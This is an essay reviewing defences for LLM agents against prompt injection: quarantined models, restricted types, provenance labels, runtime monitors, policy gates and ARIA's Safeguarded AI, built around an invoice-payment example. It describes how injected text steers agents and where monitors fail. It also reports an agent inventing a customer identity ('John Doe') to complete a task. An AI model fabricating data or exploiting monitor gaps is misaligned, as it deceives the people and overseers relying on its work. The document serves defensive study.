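Counting bits is a sensible way to judge whether an instruction could get through, but a bad way to judge the possible damage. For example, the answer to "Did the roofers finish on time?" is only one bit, but it determines whether the company pays £11,400.

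Jacob and colleagues base their defence on restricted types. The quarantined model may pass on whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and items from a fixed list, but never free text. Their shopping agent has to use product reviews that anyone could have written. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews. Using the median also protects the buyer from a few dishonest reviewers, though not from a majority. If nine honest reviews score 8 for support and a rival plants one that scores 0, the median is still 8.

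Restricted types work poorly for some jobs. A bug report is useful largely because of its explanation, and a list of file and line numbers leaves most of that explanation out. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets the reading model send free-text hints of up to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. It assumes that a successful injection against a strong current model needs to be longer than that, and adds a detector to check each hint.

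Ordinary websites mix text with buttons, and a click could buy a product or answer a stranger's review. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) labels each part of a page by its origin, such as the site's developer, a user or an advertiser. A model assigns these labels based on the page's structure, seeing an element's surroundings before its contents. Software then removes content that the task doesn't need and disables buttons outside the task. In a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites, about 0.1% of the paths to page elements could still have exposed the labelling step to attacker-controlled text.

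### Security and completed tasks

Each of these defences stops nearly all the attacks in its own tests, but they differ in how much useful work they let the agent do. AgentDojo, which is used in several of the studies, has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software.

| Defence | Test | Attacks that succeed, without → with defence | Tasks completed when not under attack, without → with |
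|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (Hu and colleagues) | AgentDojo | 41.5% → 0% | 61.9% → 30.9% |
| Restricted types (Jacob and colleagues) | Shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Restricted types (Jacob and colleagues) | Scheduling meetings | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Restricted types (Jacob and colleagues) | Fixing bugs | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |
| Short hints (Hu and colleagues) | Fixing bugs | 97.0% → 0% | 61.2% → 62.5% |
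| Short hints (Hu and colleagues) | AgentDojo | 41.5% → 0.1% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| Page labels (Villa and colleagues) | Web tasks | 85.5% → 0.7% | 29.9% → 26.6% |

The result for CaMeL probably understates its performance. Hu and colleagues allowed it three attempts at a plan instead of ten to save compute, and they reported its original score as about 35%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs tasks about as well as an unprotected agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects CaMeL's disadvantage to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But better models won't help much if the right plan depends on what the agent finds along the way. CaMeL reportedly completed none of the tasks in a newer benchmark where tasks change like this.

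FIDES involved a similar tradeoff. When its policies were switched on, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 152 against a basic agent. With GPT-4o, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of its tasks across the four environments, and FIDES completed 50%. Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file, such as an invoice, and carry out the instructions in it, which the labels are meant to prevent.

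Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to the defences, because the unprotected agent in them acts freely, whereas real products stop and ask a person before most consequential steps. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a policy. The researchers' own agent can also ask the user to endorse a text once, so an email listing ten errands needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals. On AgentDojo, this agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES.

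Endorsement suits a list of errands better than a completion notice. An employee can easily see that Hartley's notice contains no hidden instructions, but can't tell from it whether the roof has tiles. Once the employee endorses the notice, the label "trusted" also applies to its claim about the roof, though the employee has checked only for hidden instructions.

### What the guarantees cover

The most precise statement of such a guarantee comes from Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, who protect an agent's long-term memory. Their system trusts only what the user types and what somebody confirms at a gate, which displays the exact value, its source and the original instruction. They proved two theorems and had Lean check them:

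- **Action integrity.** Every input to a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity.** Take two runs that differ only in their untrusted content. If the gate shows the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the agent behaves identically in both.

The theorems assume that the system labels sources correctly, that stored content doesn't change, and that the gate displays values accurately. Jiang and colleagues use "trust" to mean provenance and authorization, "not factual correctness".

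A confirmation authorizes more than a manager might expect, because it applies to a value and a tool but not to a particular job or to the other inputs. If an employee confirms "28 April" for the payment tool when paying Hartley, the agent may later give the same tool 28 April as the painter's completion date without asking again.

For designs like CaMeL, the guarantee takes a different form. Let A(v) be the action that the program takes when the supplier's pages yield the values v. Whatever the supplier writes, the agent's action belongs to the set

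{A(v) : v has the permitted types}.

In the Hartley program, the account number comes from the company's register and the amount can't exceed the contract price. The agent can therefore only hold the money or pay Hartley Roofing up to £12,000. No wording on the page can make it pay a stranger, delete a file or send the contract to a competitor, even if the quarantined model follows every instruction the supplier writes.

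The page can still affect what the agent does, because the program uses the date to decide whether to pay. Hartley could finish only half the roof and still get paid by writing 28 April. Untrusted text can't add an action to the plan, but it can determine which of the planned actions the agent takes.

The designers of these systems acknowledge this. Jacob and colleagues list misinformation among the things their types don't prevent. Villa and colleagues regard fake reviews as a matter for the site's moderators. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that collects a month's invoices, using a separate model to decide whether each file is an invoice. At most, a malicious file would be wrongly marked as an invoice, and an attacker could get the same result by sending a real one. These defences therefore mostly limit attackers to the kinds of deceit that companies faced before they had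 agents.

The reduction isn't quite complete, because an injection can also corrupt the quarantined model's answer. The notice might show human readers 4 May while the model returns 28 April. The variable *stated completion date* is then wrong, and the calculation from Hartley's reliability no longer applies, because it depends on the agent knowing what the notice states. A simple program that copies the date from a fixed field removes this problem. Hartley can still lie, but the lie is then on record where an auditor can find it.

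The guarantees also start from a plan that the privileged model wrote. Costa and colleagues note that a model can misinterpret its user even when all the data is trustworthy. If the privileged model takes "on time" to mean the original deadline when the manager meant the extended one, it will write the wrong program, and the defences will protect that program from outside interference.

Twin Agent gives up a formal guarantee so that it can complete more tasks. An attack that Hu and colleagues built specifically against it succeeded in 4.7% of attempts. Its hints are also easily long enough to carry a false claim such as "Work finished 28 April", which is only 22 characters.

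### A camera can film a staged scene

The distinction between a claim and its truth has a close parallel in vision. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the example of a drone whose camera and laser scanner take readings of nearby objects. The objects' actual sizes and shapes are latent variables that cause those readings. The car's variable *pedestrian ahead* and the company's variable *on time* are both latent in this sense, and the agent has to infer each from what it observes.

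People can also stage what a camera records. Hartley could send the company a sharp, genuine photograph of the finished roof on the house next door. A vision system would be correct to label it "finished roof", but the company would still pay for a roof that is only half finished.

Who controls the source matters most here. A supplier can type a false date in a second or photograph a different roof in a few minutes. To deceive a camera that the company has mounted across the street, the supplier would have to build an elaborate fake or lay many real tiles. In terms of the earlier calculation, a dishonest supplier might post a false notice for every late job but could rarely fool the company's camera, so the camera would provide much stronger evidence. A report from the company's own inspector would have much the same advantage, even though it consists of words.

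Vision does have one advantage. A conventional object detector returns only positions and items from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "bicyclist", so a poster can make its output wrong but cannot give it a new task. The detector's output types are restricted from the start, while an agent that reads text needs a quarantined model and a policy to get the same restriction. The advantage disappears if designers replace the detector with a general model that takes in images and follows instructions. Villa and colleagues cite attacks that use altered images against web agents, and Prismata's protection covers only text.

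## Guarantees stated over actions instead of meanings

When untrusted text is isolated, a supplier can influence only which permitted action the agent takes. Designers can also write the safety specification in terms of those actions, so that checking it doesn't require interpreting any document. For example, a verifier can check the rule "Never send more than £12,000 to Hartley's account" by reading the tool call that sends the money, because the rule depends only on the account and the amount, which are both arguments of that call.

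Not every rule can take this form. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) separates policies with a concrete definition from fuzzy ones, such as a rule against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It recommends hard, deterministic enforcement for concrete policies, and uses the name "Pretty Please" for merely asking a model to comply. The methods available for fuzzy policies work only some of the time.

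### Three rules for the invoice agent

Rules about actions can restrict the arguments of a tool call, the total spent, the permitted recipients, the order of steps, and steps that nobody can undo. Suppose the company gives its agent two tools. One places a payment in a queue, where an employee can cancel it, and the other releases the payment to the bank. Three rules govern the release of an amount m to an account a:

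| Rule | The agent may release the payment only if | Values read from text |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | a is in the company's register, and paid(a) + m ≤ limit(a) | None |
| Waiting | the same payment has been in the queue for 48 hours, and nobody has cancelled it | None |
| Punctuality | completion date ≤ deadline | The completion date, and the deadline if the agent takes it from the contract |

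Here paid(a) is the total the company has already sent to account a, and limit(a) is a figure an employee sets when registering the account, which is £12,000 for Hartley. The agent still takes m from the invoice, but the recipient rule holds for any value of m.

Small differences in wording can make a guarantee depend once more on how the agent reads a document. "No invoice number receives more than one payment" appears to be a rule about actions, but the agent reads the invoice number from a document. If it misreads a digit on a second copy, the rule allows the duplicate payment. The recipient rule blocks the duplicate without using the invoice number, because two payments of £11,400 together exceed the £12,000 limit.

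The recipient rule limits how much a misreading can cost but doesn't make misreadings less common. If the agent misreads at least one field on 2.5% of invoices, as assumed earlier, and no misreading can cost more than £12,000, the expected loss is at most £300 per invoice. Without a limit, one misplaced decimal point could empty the company's bank account. The waiting rule may reduce the loss further, but only if somebody checks the queue.

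If a company dropped the punctuality rule, its proof would have no perception gap. The proof would guarantee that the agent never sends Hartley more than £12,000, but the agent might still send £11,400 for a roof with no tiles.

### Guards that need no perception

*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia et al., 2022) recommends specifying safety for the whole system, as the five-metre rule does for a car. Engineers then use that specification to work out what the perception component has to deliver, because the car still has to detect obstacles to follow the rule.

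*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains when a system can enforce such a rule without learned perception. The paper divides a world model into a local model, which records the current state of the surroundings, and a domain model, which describes how things behave. A guard is a component that checks a system's actions and overrides unsafe ones. Engineers can usually write the guard's domain model by hand, but its checks are useless if the local model is wrong.

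They call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no machine learning for perception or action. One example is a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system supplies its position, and conventional guidance brings it back if it strays. A self-driving car whose guard relies on a learned object detector is "unassuredly guarded", even if engineers have proved everything else about the guard. By this test, the invoice agent's guard is assured for the recipient and waiting rules but not for the punctuality rule.

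Assured guards tend to be crude. For example, an emergency brake that reacts to any obstacle will stop a car for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider adding a second perception system, trained and designed differently, to catch the first one's mistakes. But some cases are hard for both systems, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that the two would fail independently.

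They solve this by using diversity to make the crude guard's interventions rare, while basing the guarantee on the guard alone. Nuclear power stations similarly use a control system to run the plant, a limitation system to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system to provide the guarantee. The limitation system is valuable mainly because emergency shutdowns are expensive. For the invoice agent, a second model that rereads the completion notice could act as the limitation system by holding doubtful payments, while the spending limit provides the guarantee.

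Bloomfield and Rushby also advise narrowing the conditions in which a system operates. They suggest dividing driving into very small domains, each with its own guard, such as radar and emergency braking in traffic, or cameras with speed control on highways. A simple, assured detector would recognise the domain and select the guard. Designers can also change the job so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track.

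The company could build the equivalent of that track by paying automatically only when the supplier has used the company's online form, the job has a single recorded deadline, and the amount is within the limit. An ordinary program can check all three conditions and send every other invoice to an employee. For invoices that meet the conditions, the agent doesn't have to interpret a date, though the supplier may still enter a false one.

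Bloomfield and Rushby are not optimistic about proofs for AI in general, despite these methods. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative", and recommend guards because they think nobody understands learned components well enough to assure them directly.

### What runtime monitors achieve

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews 38 studies and finds that the most mature way to enforce safety is runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works. Two of the survey's headline results need closer examination because both come from systems that don't prove their actions safe.

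*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reports a monitor that cut unsafe behaviour by a household agent by 65.37%. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, ran in simulated homes with rules such as never leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It uses 30 recorded runs of a task to estimate how often each situation leads to each of the others, and it intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe drops below a threshold.

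| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent and let it re-plan | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings did better than the more lenient version of stopping on both measures. The strictest version was safest, but mainly because the agent seldom finished anything. With warnings, the agent completed fewer than half its tasks; the survey's figure of 80.4% is a percentage of the unmonitored agent's completion rate. Thirty runs are also too few for the formal guarantee that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe, since even its weaker version needs at least 185. The experiment also didn't test perception, because a simulator can report directly whether the stove is on.

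The other result is the "verifier tax". According to the survey, the verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly in most settings. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran two small open models through 2,970 attempts at tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop and includes written policies that the agent must follow. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, prompted to check each proposed action, so it could misunderstand the policy just as the agent could.

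| Model and domain | Tasks completed, without → with policy verifier | Completed with no violation, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The survey lists the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the share of tasks completed safely. These figures don't support that wording, because safe success was already close to zero without a verifier and adding the policy verifier never lowered it. The measurable downside was extra computation, since agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

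The 94% figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. An audit found invented data, such as made-up customer identifiers, in 93.7% of that model's runs there, so the verifier and the audit must have been counting different things. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's system accepted this as identification, and the agent completed the task.

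A language model reading the proposed call may not flag "John Doe". Sah and colleagues therefore propose a gate that rejects any identifier absent from earlier tool results. This is an action-level rule, much like SOTERIA's requirement that a refund amount come from an earlier lookup, and it requires no judgement about what the conversation meant.

The survey rates its nine principal claims using GRADE, a scale developed for medical research. Seven received the lowest rating, Very Low, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. These seven include the verifier tax and a claim that ProbGuard can warn of traffic violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

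The survey also describes Agent-C, a system with the opposite result. It uses a solver to steer the model towards a permitted tool call while the model is still writing the call. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Offering the agent a permitted alternative may therefore avoid much of the loss in task success that comes from blocking its actions.

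### Checking tool calls with ordinary programs

Even plain blocking can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four short programs, called gates, for a later version of the airline tasks. Before a booking changes, each gate checks the proposed call against the database and a policy rule. The check matters because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the observed failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

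With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repetition gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single smaller test. Blocking a forbidden cancellation prevents a change that may ruin the task permanently and lets the agent try something permitted. The gates brought no improvement in simulated shop tasks, where the tools already enforce most of the rules.

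One task shows the advantage of not interpreting text. A customer gives the agent false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across two older models and several settings, agents with the cancellation gate handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without gates did so in at most one of 16. The gate takes the facts from the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect it. The Hartley agent can't do the same for the completion date, because the company's database has no independent record of when the roofers finished.

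Gates can also enforce mistakes. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based security system for agents' tools, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". When Reddy and colleagues compared blocked calls with the correct solutions, they found that the cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but a gate for baggage rules was right in only 2 of 42 cases.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into gates. The software accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't unlock a payment by asserting that the user approved it. The share of database-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the shop tasks. The airline starting figure is 36.8% if the policy's clause about customer confirmation is read as letting one confirmation cover several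 changes.

The rules needed a lot of repair before use. Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 had structural defects. For the shop, the model turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the ones that authenticate. Simple checks on tool names and arguments caught such errors.

Errors of meaning got past those checks. A telephone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the system produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 requests from successful runs. Writing an action-level rule still requires interpreting the policy, even if a program can then enforce the rule without interpretation.

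One of their banking tests closely resembles the Hartley payment. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the recipient's account number appears only in that file. The compiled rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. It blocks payment to an account number planted by an attacker, but it also blocks payment of the genuine bill. Across all the banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% without the gate to zero with it, and the success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

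In 8 of 288 attacked runs, however, the agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permits. The invoice agent's recipient rule has the same weakness. A misreading could send Hartley's money to the painter if the painter is in the register and the amount is within the painter's limit.

The loss of useful work can be much larger. In a simulated workplace chat system, repairing one rule stopped all the attacks that had still been getting through, but cut success on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports from field tests that overly strict policies lead developers to switch the protection off altogether.

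Richer policies may avoid some of these refusals. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which tracks the events that influenced each action, even when they involve several agents. Yu and colleagues report that on six selected customer-service tasks, FORGE raised the number of successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90. A company could use FORGE to permit a payment based on an inspector's message but refuse one based only on the supplier's, though FORGE can't verify that the inspector looked at the right roof.

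### Where ARIA's programme went

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards problems that formal rules can mostly handle. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple recalls that he had expected to choose none of the teams applying to develop specialised machine learning. ARIA redirected £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof, according to its revised thesis of May 2026. In the thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

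The first application in the thesis is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. A good precedent is an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

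A firewall also receives input from strangers, but engineers have defined the format of that input in advance. They can write a rule about which connections to allow in terms of addresses and keys, without considering what any message means. Such a rule is much like the recipient rule and unlike the punctuality rule.

The programme is also funding work on specifications. Ammann writes that as AI makes proofs cheaper, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then examine carefully. ARIA wants tools that help people work out and state their requirements, even when knowledge of them is tacit or spread across several people. It also wants tools to audit the stated requirements for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Asking a manager about imaginary roofing jobs to find out what "on time" means is a simple version of both.

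For rules, this substantially answers the critics. Hatfield-Dodds objected that using a world model and a specification only moves the problem to getting those two right, and ARIA now funds work on that.

This answer is much weaker for facts. An audit can reveal that the punctuality rule relies on a supplier's date, but it can't establish when each new job ended. The closest the thesis comes to addressing this is runtime monitoring that checks whether observations fit the model of the environment. Like cross-field rules, such a monitor could flag an impossible completion date but not a plausible wrong one.

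In practice, the programme has accepted the critics' limit on scope for now, which fits Ammann's doubts about formal specifications for chatbots. But its leaders haven't said that the limit is permanent. Dalrymple says the applications were chosen because the programme needed results sooner and information technology gives faster feedback, and he hopes the tools will eventually handle "more informal knowledge". The thesis lists supply chains and the integration of health records among possible applications. Health records include notes that doctors wrote for each other, so a project on them would have to interpret written language. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and a verified firewall would not test that ability.
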